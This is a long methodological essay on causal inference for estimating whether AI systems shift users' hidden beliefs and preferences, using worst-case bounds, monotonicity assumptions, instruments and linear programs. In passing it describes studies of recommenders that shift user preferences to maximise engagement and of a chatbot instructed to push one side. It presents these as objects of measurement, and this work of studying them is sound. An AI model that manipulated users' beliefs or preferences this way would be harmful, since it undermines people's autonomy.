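# Bounds and sensitivity analysis for an AI's influence on hidden beliefs and preferences

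## What does it mean to say that an AI has shifted a hidden belief or preference?

AI systems answer people's questions, argue with them and choose what they read, and any of these can change what a person believes or wants. Measuring such a change is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen under one course of action rather than another. This case is hard because nobody can observe a belief directly, so researchers must infer it from a survey answer, a click or a donation. Statisticians call such hidden quantities latent. A latent state is a belief, preference or other mental state that others can know only through reports or behaviour.

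A person's behaviour can differ from their latent beliefs and preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, treat changed preferences as a side effect of systems that change behaviour, such as recommenders that learn a user's tastes and alter what the user does online. They also distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, so showing that a shift happened does not show that it wronged anyone. A shift has a size as well as a direction. Someone who opposes a policy may still oppose it but with less conviction, so *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends measuring how far a belief moved as well as whether the person changed sides.

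### Potential outcomes and baselines

Causal inference defines an effect by comparing two versions of the same person's future. Let B_i(1) stand for the belief that user *i* would hold after using the AI system, and B_i(0) for the belief that the same user would hold at the same moment under some stated alternative. These two values are the user's potential outcomes. The effect on that user is B_i(1) − B_i(0), and the average treatment effect, written τ, is the mean of these differences over all *n* users:

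τ = (1/n) × Σ [B_i(1) − B_i(0)]

Only one of the two futures happens, so half of the values in this formula are always missing. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) concentrates on averages for this reason. Comparing a user's belief before and after a conversation does not solve this problem. In Ding's example, a headache goes away after an aspirin but might have gone away without it, so the person before the pill and the person after it count as two separate units, each with one potential outcome missing.

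The notation relies on two assumptions. First, the treatment has one well-defined version, or at least no variation that matters for the outcome. "Using a chatbot" violates this assumption if the underlying model or its instructions differ between users in ways that affect belief. Second, one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. This assumption fails if a user repeats the assistant's arguments to friends in the comparison group.

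A belief or preference is a latent state, so we can't directly observe any of its potential outcomes, including the one that occurs. *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models* (2025) therefore defines the average treatment effect on the latent outcome rather than on the recorded data. Fu and Green (2025) do the same in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, which studies experiments that measure one hidden quantity in several imperfect ways. They note that a latent variable has no natural unit, so they use the scale of one chosen measure. If that measure is a questionnaire, a 20-point shift in a belief means 20 points on that questionnaire's scale.

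The baseline is the alternative used to define B_i(0), and a claim of influence is meaningful only relative to one. It could be no system at all, a neutral system that discusses the topic without taking sides, a policy that picks its outputs at random, or a static text. If an assistant argues for a new tax, its effect relative to no system includes any change that would have come from the user just thinking about the tax for ten minutes, while its effect relative to a neutral assistant includes only what the advocacy added.

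Whether an AI appears to have shifted a belief depends on what it is compared with. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about a question of public policy, finance or health, while others turned over static information cards, and everyone rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers picked cards that favoured one side and told the model to favour one side too. In the health task, participants chose between two invented food supplements. There, the model with a side to promote but no instruction to use manipulative techniques strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. The model may still well have moved people compared with no information at all, so this result doesn't show that it weakened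 beliefs or left them unchanged.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used two baselines for systems that select content. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they admit is very crude, since people's tastes change without any help and every such change counts against the system. The second is the way preferences would drift if the recommender showed random items, which approximates having no recommender. For each baseline, they computed how engaging the items a user picked would have been to the same user with the baseline preferences. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement scored −0.08 against initial preferences and −1.09 against the random feed. A version trained with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 6.21 and 4.57, so it did better on both baselines, though by different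 margins. They used simulated users because there is no ground truth about real people's preferences to check such scores against.

### One diagram, two gaps

Researchers often draw causal assumptions as a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, adapted such diagrams to AI systems by giving the system's decision its own kind of node. An arrow into that node marks information available to the system when it decides. One of their examples is a recommender whose posts alter a user's opinion, with posts and opinion together determining clicks. A similar diagram serves for a conversational assistant:

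U → W → A → B → R, together with U → B

- U is a leaning that the user already has and that nobody records.
- W is the message the user writes, which U shapes.
- A is the reply the AI chooses after reading W.
- B is the user's later belief, which depends on both A and U.
- R is the report through which a researcher learns about B, for instance a survey answer.

In a simple example, half of the users got an assistant that argued for a claim (A = 1), and the other half got one that took no side (A = 0). Judging by their later answers, 60% of the first group believe the claim, compared with 40% of the second, a raw gap of 20 percentage points.

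The assistant may have caused only part of the gap, or none of it. It may have argued for the claim whenever a user's message showed some sympathy for it, and stayed neutral otherwise. The users who heard the argument would then have leaned towards the claim from the start, and 60% of them might have held it whatever the assistant wrote. U would then be a confounder, a variable that influences both what the AI does and the user's later state. U can influence the AI without being observed, because the user's message carries information about it.

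Confounding can reverse the sign of an effect as well as exaggerate it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients whose treatment lowers a health score by about 0.5 on average, though some individuals benefit. If a perfect doctor knows each patient's individual effect and treats only those the treatment will not harm, the treated patients score 2.17 higher than the untreated. If the doctor instead assigns treatment by flipping a coin, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. An assistant that tailors its replies to each user resembles the perfect doctor, but with much poorer information.

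The other gap is between B and R. Someone who has spent ten minutes with a persuasive assistant may tick "agree" because the researchers seem to want that answer, or "disagree" out of irritation, without changing their belief. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines differential measurement error as error whose size varies with another variable. Here that variable is exposure to the AI, so the diagram needs an extra arrow from A to R. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* repeats advice from the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins to draw the diagram first as if every measurement were perfect and then add measurement error, which keeps the two problems separate.

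A short equation shows how they add up. When the two groups are of equal size,

raw gap in reports = τ + C + M

C is the difference that would remain between the two groups' true beliefs if both received the same treatment, averaged over the two possible treatments. M is the difference between the groups' average reporting errors. In the example, the effect, C and M must add up to 20 points, but the data don't determine their individual values. The effect could be 20 with no confounding or distortion (C = 0 and M = 0), zero with C = 20 and M = 0, or 5 with C = 5 and M = 10.

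An experimenter who assigns A by coin flip removes the arrow from W to A. The two groups then have the same mix of prior leanings, apart from chance, so C disappears, but M does not change. Fu and Green therefore list two separate assumptions: that the treatment is random with respect to people's potential latent outcomes, and that it is unrelated to the errors made in measuring them. The coin flip satisfies the first, but the second has to be justified by the design of the questions or by an argument about how people answer. The equation also leaves out a practical threat, selection bias, which *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* lists alongside confounding and measurement bias. It would arise here if users who disliked the assistant left before the final question.

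### Why more data may not help

Recruiting more users does not separate τ from C and M. With 1,000 people in the running example, 500 in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points on either side of the raw gap. With 100,000 people, it extends about 0.6 points. The analyst then knows the raw gap almost exactly but still cannot tell an effect of 20 points from no effect, because either could produce the same 60% and 40%.

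Econometricians describe this situation in terms of identification. An effect is point identified when the data and the assumptions together allow exactly one value. It is partially identified when they allow a range of values, called the identified set, that more data of the same kind would not narrow. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari 2020), a survey of the field, opens with a case from the economist Charles Manski. Researchers interview homeless people and return six months later to learn how many have a home, but they can find only some of them. If they find 80%, and half of those have a home, then between 40% and 60% of the whole group do. Interviewing twice as many people would not change that range if a fifth of them still went missing. Finding more of the missing people or making a credible assumption about them would narrow it.

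Molinari extends the argument to treatment effects by treating the potential outcome that a person did not experience as a missing value. If the analyst assumes only that the outcome scale is bounded, the identified set for an average treatment effect always includes zero. Molinari argues against viewing identification as all or nothing. An analyst can start with what the data alone imply, add assumptions one at a time, and report how much each narrows the range. Readers can then see which parts of a conclusion rest on evidence and which rest on assumptions.

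Sensitivity analysis works in the opposite direction, starting with assumptions strong enough to yield a single number, for instance that the two groups of users had the same prior leanings and reported their beliefs equally accurately. The analyst then relaxes the more doubtful assumptions by stated amounts and records how much the answer changes.

### Three meanings of "no shift"

The claim that an AI did not change its users' beliefs can mean that the average effect is zero, that the effect on every user is zero, or that the effect is too small to matter.

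Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, traces the hypothesis that the average effect is zero to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and the hypothesis that the effect is zero for every person to Ronald Fisher. Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, but Neyman's implies Fisher's only if the effect is the same for everyone. For example, an assistant that persuaded a tenth of its users to adopt a belief and another tenth to drop it would satisfy Neyman's hypothesis, even though it changed the beliefs of a fifth of its users.

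Failing to reject one of these hypotheses is not necessarily good news, because a test can miss a false hypothesis. In one simulation, Ding drew potential outcomes for 100 units whose individual effects varied, so Fisher's hypothesis was false by construction. He then ran 1,000 random experiments on them, each with 70 units treated and 30 untreated. Fisher's randomisation test, applied to the difference in means, rejected the false hypothesis in 8 of the 1,000. Ding deliberately chose an awkward case, with unequal groups and unequal spreads, but an analyst with real data would have no guarantee of an easier one.

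To claim that an effect is too small to matter, researchers have to set an equivalence margin before the study, which is the largest effect they will count as negligible, and then show that the effect lies inside it. With a margin of 2 points on the average effect, a true average shift of 1 point would be negligible even though Neyman's and Fisher's hypotheses are both false. If a study of 1,000 users estimated an effect of exactly zero, with 6 points of sampling error on either side, it would not show that the effect is negligible, because that range extends beyond the margin.

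## Why do usage logs not reveal the size of the shift?

An AI company can log every message its users write and every reply its system gives. This log is enough to remove confounding if it contains everything the system used to choose a reply and the choice was partly random. In the diagram, the user's prior leaning U affects the reply A only through the message W. Among users who wrote the same message, differences in the replies therefore come from chance and are unrelated to what those users already believed.

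The analyst can therefore compare users who wrote the same message and average the results. Let R(a) be the answer a user would later give to the researcher after receiving reply *a*. Then

average of R(a) = Σ_w (average answer among users with W = w and A = a) × (share of all users with W = w)

In the running example, suppose 500 of the 1,000 users wrote a sympathetic message. The assistant argued for the claim 80% of the time after a sympathetic message and 20% of the time after any other message.

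| Message | Reply | Users | Later agreed with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Argued | 400 | 260 (65%) |
| Sympathetic | Neutral | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Other | Argued | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Other | Neutral | 400 | 140 (35%) |

These counts give the same 60% and 40% as before. But among users with the same kind of message, the gap is only 5 points, so the argument raised agreement by 5 points and confounding produced the other 15. Even here, the log shows only the effect on people's answers, and some of the 5 points could be politeness towards the researcher.

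### Where the best case fails

The AI's reply may depend on something missing from the log, such as a memory of earlier chats or a photo that the company deletes for privacy. An outside researcher who receives only the messages has this problem even if the company's own log is complete.

A company can also create the problem by ignoring data it has. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that records two features of each user. Its recommender uses only the first feature on Day 1 and both on Day 2. The team then decides that the second feature isn't worth the engineering effort, and trains a new model on Day 2's log without it. Leaving the feature out makes it a confounder, because on Day 2 it influenced both what users saw and whether they clicked. In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the click rate fell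 on Day 3, when the new model went live. It recovered on Day 4, because the model then learned from a day on which the recommender had used only the first feature.

Companies often run A/B tests, in which two versions of a system serve different users. Merkov and colleagues simulated such tests and trained both versions on a shared log. The version that lacked a feature the other had did worse for as long as the test ran, so waiting a day would not have helped. Training each version on its own log fixed this but left each with less data. A researcher could make the same mistake by studying chats without the user profile that the assistant had read. The simulations concern clicks, so they don't show how large the error would be for beliefs.

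Even a complete log is not enough if some users could never have received some replies. Every treatment must have some chance of occurring at every value of the confounder, a condition that D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, calls positivity and others call overlap. If the assistant always argued for the claim after a sympathetic message, the second row of the table would be empty, and the analyst would have to guess what those users would have said after a neutral reply. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but this may not help much, because a model can vary its phrasing and still take the same side with every user of a given kind.

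People also choose whether to use the assistant. Randomness in the replies lets an analyst compare one reply with another among users, but the log contains no non-users. To compare using the assistant with not using it, the analyst has to find non-users elsewhere, and they may already differ from users in other ways. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem with films, where people pick films by directors they like and then tend to like those films. Similarly, someone who is already starting to favor a new tax may be more likely both to ask an assistant about it and to support it a month later.

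Conversations add a complication because a user's second message is affected by the first reply and affects the second reply. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the first reply argues for the claim, and arguing raises the share of sympathetic second messages from 50% to 70%. Suppose also that, whichever first reply they received, 60% of users who write a sympathetic second message end up believing the claim, compared with 35% of the rest. Arguing for the claim in the first reply then raises belief by 5 points (0.2 × 25). Comparing only users with the same second message would hide this effect, because the first reply changes belief only by changing that message. But ignoring the message would give a wrong estimate of the second reply's effect, because the assistant chose that reply after reading the message.

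An analyst can estimate the total effect by working forwards through the conversation, first estimating how the first reply changes the second message, and then how the second reply changes the outcome for each possible history. This requires overlap at every turn, so the number of usable conversations shrinks quickly. If a reply has a 20% chance at each of five turns, only about 32 conversations in 100,000 will contain it all five times. Hidden confounding can also enter at every turn, so bounds on the total effect have to allow for it at each one.

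### Inferring the missing confounder

An analyst whose log lacks a confounder might try to infer it from the user's other behaviour. Wang and colleagues did this for recommenders. They first modelled which films each user watches, assuming that patterns across many films reflect what drives people's choices. From this model they computed a "substitute confounder" and included it in a second model that predicts ratings. Their example is a woman who mostly watches westerns but enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. The method gives those two ratings extra weight because she was unlikely to come across the films.

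This approach, known as the deconfounder, doesn't work without further assumptions. D'Amour proved that even someone who knew exactly how the hidden confounder relates to the treatments could not work out the effects from the data without restricting the form of the outcome model, unless there was no confounding. In one of his examples, effects with the wrong sign and effects nearly twice the true size fit the data as well as the true effects do. Adding more treatments doesn't necessarily narrow this range. If there were enough to reveal the confounder exactly, overlap would fail, because people with different leanings would never share a history.

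*Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small numerical example. Half of all users have a hidden trait, such as high social status. Among users with a particular history of recommendations, 10% have the trait and 60% like a certain item. (The paper prints 20% for the trait, but its result follows from 10%.) The aim is to find the share of all users who would like the item if everyone had that history.

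The answer depends on how many of the 10% with the trait like the item. If all of them do, the rate is 100% with the trait and about 56% without it, which averages to 78% over all users. If none of them do, the rates are 0% and about 67%, which average to 33%. Both cases fit the data perfectly, as does every case in between.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues add a proxy, an observed variable that the hidden trait influences and that has no other connection to the outcome. They suggest the prices of a user's recent purchases as a proxy for social status. Continuing the example with invented numbers, suppose that among users with this history, 25% of big spenders and 5% of small spenders have the trait, and 52.5% of big spenders and 62.5% of small spenders like the item. Big spenders are 20 percentage points more likely to have the trait and 10 points less likely to like the item, so the trait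 must lower liking by 50 points. Then 15% of users with the trait and 65% of those without it like the item, and the answer for all users is exactly 40%.

This single answer rests on six assumptions, including standard ones such as overlap. The proxy must not affect the outcome directly, and it must carry enough information about the trait. The hidden trait must also be recoverable from the data, at least up to a relabelling of its values. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three real datasets, each of which included ratings or clicks on randomly chosen items. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.574, 0.646 and 0.409, while the best alternative on each dataset scored 0.553, 0.641 and 0.408. These are small improvements in predicting clicks and high ratings, and the experiments did not test whether a proxy would recover a change in belief.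 For a chatbot, a user's past votes might serve as a proxy for political leaning, but only if the votes had no separate influence on how the user answers the final question.

Wang and Blei, who invented the deconfounder, and their critics now largely agree that it needs strong assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, constructed cases in which it fails. Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, replied that those cases break the method's assumptions, one of which is that no hidden confounder affects only a single treatment. Ogburn and colleagues regard two of the assumptions in that reply as new, but accept that the assumptions are sufficient. It is hard to check whether they hold in practice. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang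 and Blei*, point out that a confounder of many treatments can be rewritten as several confounders of single treatments, and the reverse, so telling them apart takes knowledge of the causal structure. Applying the method to conversations has a more basic problem, because successive replies to one user causally depend on each other. In an earlier reply to critics, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei advise against using the method when treatments depend on each other in this way, as in a time series.

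### Reading preferences from clicks

Even a log without confounding records only behaviour, while the shift we want to measure is in hidden beliefs and preferences. Carroll and colleagues tried to connect the two for recommenders in 2022 by modelling each user as having a hidden state that includes their current preferences. In their model, at each step the recommender shows a selection of items, the user picks one, and the hidden state changes in response to what the user saw.

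To get from clicks to preferences, they assumed that they knew how preferences produce clicks:

probability of picking item x ∝ (share of x in the selection) × exp(β × match between x and the user's preferences)

The number β sets how reliably the user picks the best match. A neural network took a user's past selections and clicks as input and produced a probability distribution over the user's preferences. The formula turned this distribution into predicted clicks, and training adjusted the network until the predictions fitted the real choices. The data were 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 of them used for training. The trajectories came from recommenders that chose much of their content at random, so overlap was better than in most commercial logs.

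Carroll and colleagues then defined "safe shifts", meaning changes in preference that they trusted not to be especially harmful. They treated the two baselines described earlier, initial preferences and a random feed, as safe, and a recommender's total score was its engagement plus its score against each of them. With full knowledge of how the simulated users change, the engagement-maximising recommender, which used reinforcement learning, scored 7.49 on engagement but only 6.33 in total. The penalised version scored 5.28 and 16.05, so it gave up about 30% of the engagement for a much higher total. (Path-specific objectives, a different approach, aim to stop a system from gaining anything by changing the user.)

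Outside a simulation, nobody knows how users change, so the results with the learned model matter more. The learned model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it got the amounts wrong. It gave one unpenalised system a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. Carroll and colleagues measure the distance between actual and baseline preferences by subtracting engagement under the baseline from actual engagement. By that measure, the same system had moved its users 8.23 away from the random-feed baseline. The learned model estimated 5.01, about two fifths too low, even though it had the correct choice formula.

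The method could produce a single estimate only because it assumed a choice formula. Carroll and colleagues call some such assumption almost a necessity, and they concede in an appendix that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply identical choices. In their experiments, the mathematical form they gave to those beliefs was enough to settle on good estimates. They tested the effect of a wrong formula only by varying β, the reliability of choice, so the test didn't cover, for example, people who click out of outrage or habit. The estimates held up under a moderate error in β and got worse under a larger one. Carroll and colleagues suggest choosing between formulas by how well they predict clicks, which can rule out bad formulas but can't separate two that predict the same clicks. All of the users were simulated, so the study shows that the method can work when people choose according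 to the formula, but not whether real people choose that way.

### Changed preferences or changed choices?

If someone who used to compare several news sites now reads only an assistant's summary, their preference may have changed, so that they care less about comparing sources. Or they may care as much as ever but have slipped into a habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They split a person into a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person for longer doesn't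 help, because the result holds even if we know exactly how they behave in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify what a person wants, because for any sensible account of the person, there is another of about the same complexity in which they want the exact opposite and act against every goal they have. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some of the simplest accounts are absurd, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just acts. These results are only partly formal, since complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative" assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation cannot supply. The choice formula of Carroll and colleagues is one such assumption. Because the formula stays fixed, using it would mean treating the news reader's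 new habit as a new preference.

People do agree fairly often about each other's mistakes, so some of these assumptions may be reasonable, and weaker ones can still give a range. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that depend on framing, meaning some feature of the situation that shouldn't matter to what people want. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do so when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

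- The frame changes what people choose but not what they prefer.
- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose under either one.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from everyone else.

The 40% who opt in would also share their data under the other policy, so they prefer sharing. By the same reasoning, the 35% who opt out prefer privacy. Together, these two groups make up the 75% who choose consistently, and 53% of them prefer sharing. The other 25% follow the frame, so their preferences can't be inferred from their choices, and the share of all customers who prefer sharing lies between 40% and 65%. An analyst could get a single number by assuming that the 25% prefer sharing at the same rate as the other 75%, but Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions cast doubt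 on that assumption, because employees whose enrolment depended more on the default were also more likely to prefer being in the plan.

Under the first assumption, an assistant that may change what people want can't be the frame. A study could instead assign the assistant at random and then randomise the frame separately within each group. Suppose people without the assistant share their data at the rates above, while 50% of those with it share under opt-in and 70% under opt-out. The proportion who prefer sharing is then between 40% and 65% without the assistant and between 50% and 70% with it. The assistant's effect on that proportion could be anywhere from −15 to +30 percentage points, even though it increased sharing under both policies. If the assistant led people to make the same mistake under both policies, the third assumption would fail and the true effect could lie outside this range.

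## What can be concluded with few or no assumptions?

Suppose for now that people report their beliefs accurately, so the only missing information is what each user would have believed after a different reply. In the running example, half of the 1,000 users heard the assistant argue for the claim, and 60% of them believe it. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 would have believed it after hearing the same argument. It could be none of them or all of them, so if everyone had heard the argument, the share of believers would have been between

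0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80

By the same reasoning, if everyone had received the neutral reply, the share would have been between 0.20 and 0.70. The average treatment effect is the difference between the two shares, so it lies between −40 percentage points (0.30 − 0.70) and +60 percentage points (0.80 − 0.20).

Manski introduced bounds of this kind, which Molinari calls worst-case bounds because they require no assumptions about who received which reply or how people respond to it. They are also sharp, meaning they are the narrowest bounds that the data and assumptions justify. They can't be narrower because every value in the range corresponds to a possible population that would have produced the same data.

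### Why the range always includes zero

Looking at each user separately shows what the data leave open. An effect of +1 means the argument would make the user believe the claim, and −1 means it would stop them from believing it.

| Reply received | Later belief | Users | Possible effect on each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued | Believes | 300 | 0 or +1 |
| Argued | Doesn't believe | 200 | 0 or −1 |
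| Neutral | Believes | 200 | 0 or −1 |
| Neutral | Doesn't believe | 300 | 0 or +1 |

The upper bound of 60 points comes from setting the effect to +1 for all 600 users for whom that is possible, and the lower bound of −40 from setting it to −1 for the other 400. An effect of zero is possible for every user, so the data can never rule out an average of zero, or even Fisher's hypothesis that the assistant changed nobody's belief. The range is always 100 points wide because each user's effect has two possible values that are 1 apart.

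Worst-case bounds alone therefore can't prove or rule out influence. They do halve the range of possible effects, which ran from −100 to +100 points before the study. But recording more about each user won't narrow them further. If the analyst uses the counts given earlier to split the 1,000 users by whether they wrote a sympathetic message, the range is −40 to +60 points in both groups. Getting the earlier answer of 5 points also required assuming that the message was the only confounder.

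The range is even wider if the assistant has more than two versions. If a third of users hear an argument for the claim, a third hear one against it and a third get a neutral reply, each version's potential outcome is missing for two thirds of users. By Molinari's formula, the range for the effect of one version relative to another is 133 points wide. Missing answers would widen it further.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

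A narrower range requires an assumption about how people respond to the assistant or how it chooses its replies.

| Assumption | Effect, in points | When it is implausible |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 | |
| The argument never pushes anyone away from the claim | 0 to +60 | Some users resent being argued with |
| Users who heard the argument were already at least as inclined to believe the claim | −40 to +20 | The assistant seeks out doubters |
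| Both of these | 0 to +20 | Either of these happens |

The assumption that the argument never pushes anyone away, which econometricians call monotone treatment response, removes every −1 from the previous table. The lower bound becomes zero, and the upper bound does not change. The analyst has assumed the direction of the effect, not found it in the data, and the range still includes zero.

Molinari notes that economic theory often motivates such assumptions, for example that people demand less of a product when its price rises. Persuasion has no similar law. An attempt to persuade can backfire if the user finds the assistant pushy, distrusts the company behind it, or notices a weak argument and concludes that no better one exists. The assumption must hold for every user, so it fails if the assistant persuades most people but backfires with a few.

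The assumption about prior inclination, known as monotone treatment selection, is that if all users had received the same reply, whichever it was, those the assistant chose to give the argument would include at least as large a share of believers as the rest. The 500 users who got the neutral reply would then have reached at most 60% belief after the argument, and the 500 who heard the argument would have had at least 40% belief without it. The effect therefore can't exceed the raw gap of 60 − 40 = 20 points.

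This is plausible for an assistant that agrees with its users, since it argues for a claim when a user already seems to like it, but implausible for one that looks for people to convert. If the assistant argued mainly with doubters, the inequalities would reverse and the effect would lie between +20 and +60 points, so an analyst could conclude from the same data that the assistant influenced its users. An analyst who doesn't know how the assistant picks its targets can't choose between these two conclusions and has to use the full range of −40 to +60.

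A milder assumption compares users by the message they wrote instead of the reply they received. It holds that users who wrote a sympathetic message would be at least as likely to believe the claim as the others if everyone got the same reply, whichever reply that was. If everyone heard the argument, at most 72% of the 500 sympathetic users would believe the claim, since 260 heard it and believe the claim, and the 100 who got a neutral reply might have believed it too. By assumption, at most 72% of the others would then believe it, although the data alone would allow up to 88%. If everyone got the neutral reply, at least 28% of the others would believe the claim, so at least 28% of the sympathetic users would too, although the data alone would allow as few as 12%. This lowers the upper bound on the effect from 60 points to 72 − 28 = 44, and the lower bound stays at −40.

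One added assumption can sometimes show whether an effect is positive or negative. In *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs*, Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026) simulated data on whether a college education makes people more likely to vote. The true effect was 13 percentage points, but adjusting for parents' social status, the only recorded confounder, gave an estimate of 72. The worst-case range ran from −16 to +84. They assumed that people with high-status parents would be at least as likely to vote as others at any given level of education. This narrowed the range to between +10 and +84, which excludes zero and contains the true effect.

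### Offering the assistant at random

Researchers often can't force people to use an assistant, but they can randomly choose who is offered one. The offer is then an instrument, a variable that changes who receives the treatment but is unrelated to people's prior leanings. The baseline here is no assistant.

Suppose 60% of the people offered the assistant use it, and people who aren't offered it have no access to it. Of everyone offered the assistant, 33% use it and hold the belief, and 17% hold the belief without using it, so 50% hold the belief in total. In the group not offered the assistant, 44% hold the belief.

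Because the offer was random, 44% of people would hold the belief if nobody used the assistant, as in the second group. If everybody used it, the 33% of the first group who used it and held the belief would still hold it, and the 40% who declined the offer could all believe or all disbelieve. The share of believers would be between 33% and 73%, so the effect on the whole population is between 33 − 44 = −11 and 73 − 44 = +29 points. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of people decline the offer, and the experiment contains no information about how the assistant would affect them.

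The offer raised belief by 6 percentage points across the whole group. If it works only through use of the assistant, the 60% who took up the offer and used the assistant account for the whole increase. The average effect on them therefore has a single value, 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10, or 10 points. Among these people, 55% believe the claim with the assistant, and 45% would have believed it without.

The relevant number depends on the decision. The 10-point effect applies to people who choose to use the assistant when offered it. If a company plans to build the assistant into a search engine that everyone uses, the assistant will also reach people who would have declined it, and the relevant range is −11 to +29 points. If the analyst also assumes that the assistant never pushes anyone away from the belief, the effect on the decliners can't be negative, and the range becomes +6 to +29. In this design,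 unlike in the running example, that assumption is enough to show that the assistant changed beliefs on average.

All of this depends on the exclusion assumption, which requires the offer to affect beliefs only by getting people to use the assistant. An invitation might violate it by describing the disputed claim, which could make people think about the topic, or by making people who decline suspicious. If the invitation alone persuaded 6% of people, it could explain the entire 6-point difference between the groups, and the assistant's effect on its users could be zero.

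Cooper and colleagues found a published result that is even more fragile. Coppock and Green tested whether voting in an August 2006 primary in Michigan made people more likely to vote in November. As an instrument, they used a mailing that pressed people to vote in the primary by warning that their neighbours would learn whether they did. Under the exclusion assumption, the data determine a single value for the effect on people whom the mailing induced to vote. But if the mailing directly affected the November turnout of just over 1% of people, that effect could be positive, negative or zero. The mailing got only about 8% of people to vote in August and raised November turnout by only about 1 point, so a direct effect on very few people could account for the whole increase. For the population as a whole, the effect of voting in August lies between −52 and +40 points even if the exclusion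 assumption holds exactly, a range almost as wide as it would be without an experiment.

Data can sometimes refute the exclusion assumption but can't confirm it. If 50% of the people offered an assistant didn't use it and held the belief, while only 44% of the comparison group held the belief, the offer itself must have changed beliefs, unless the difference is due to chance. In the worked case, this check could never fail because only 40% of people decline the offer, so passing it is no evidence that the offer had no effect of its own. But when Cooper and colleagues applied a general version of the check to a study of bombing in the Vietnam War, the data contradicted the assumptions behind the instrument.

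### Finding the narrowest bounds by computer

Bounds are harder to derive by hand when people in both groups can use the assistant. One approach, also due to Manski, computes a worst-case range for each potential outcome in each group and keeps only the values that fall in both groups' ranges. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* describes the resulting bounds as tight if the average potential outcomes are the same in both groups. In 1997, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived bounds under the stronger assumption that the offer is unrelated to people's entire pattern of responses. The Balke–Pearl bounds are never wider than Manski's and can be narrower only if some people do the opposite of what the offer encourages.

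The method sorts people into types. When the offer and the belief each have two values, a person can respond to the offer in four ways (always use the assistant, never use it, use it only if offered, or use it only if not offered). Their belief can also respond to use in four ways (always believe, never believe, believe only with the assistant, or believe only without it). This makes 16 types. In the worked case, nobody can use the assistant without the offer, so only eight types remain.

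Let *a*, *n*, *p* and *r* be the shares of the population who always believe, never believe, are persuaded by the assistant and are repelled by it. The subscript 1 marks people who would accept the offer, and 0 marks those who would decline. The data impose five equations:

- a₁ + p₁ = 0.33 (use it and believe)
- n₁ + r₁ = 0.27 (use it and don't believe)
- a₀ + r₀ = 0.17 (decline and believe)
- n₀ + p₀ = 0.23 (decline and don't believe)
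- a₁ + r₁ + a₀ + r₀ = 0.44 (believe without the offer)

No share can be negative. The effect on the whole population is the share persuaded minus the share repelled, (p₁ + p₀) − (r₁ + r₀). Finding its highest and lowest values under these constraints is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, though this one can be solved by hand. The equations fix p₁ − r₁ at 0.06, while p₀ can be anything from 0 to 0.23 and r₀ anything from 0 to 0.17. The effect is therefore again between −0.11 and 0.29.

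The solution also shows what would have to be true at each end of the range. At the lower end, every believer who declined the offer would have dropped the belief after using the assistant, and none of the other decliners would have adopted it. An analyst who finds this absurd can add a constraint that limits r₀, but should have a reason for it beyond wanting a narrower range.

Some problems cannot be written as linear programs. If two hidden causes are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of two unknown shares, so the program becomes polynomial. *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2020) describes a class of diagrams and questions that always give linear programs, whose solutions are reusable formulas. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) gives conditions that can be checked on the diagram to tell whether a single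 linear program yields the sharp bounds.

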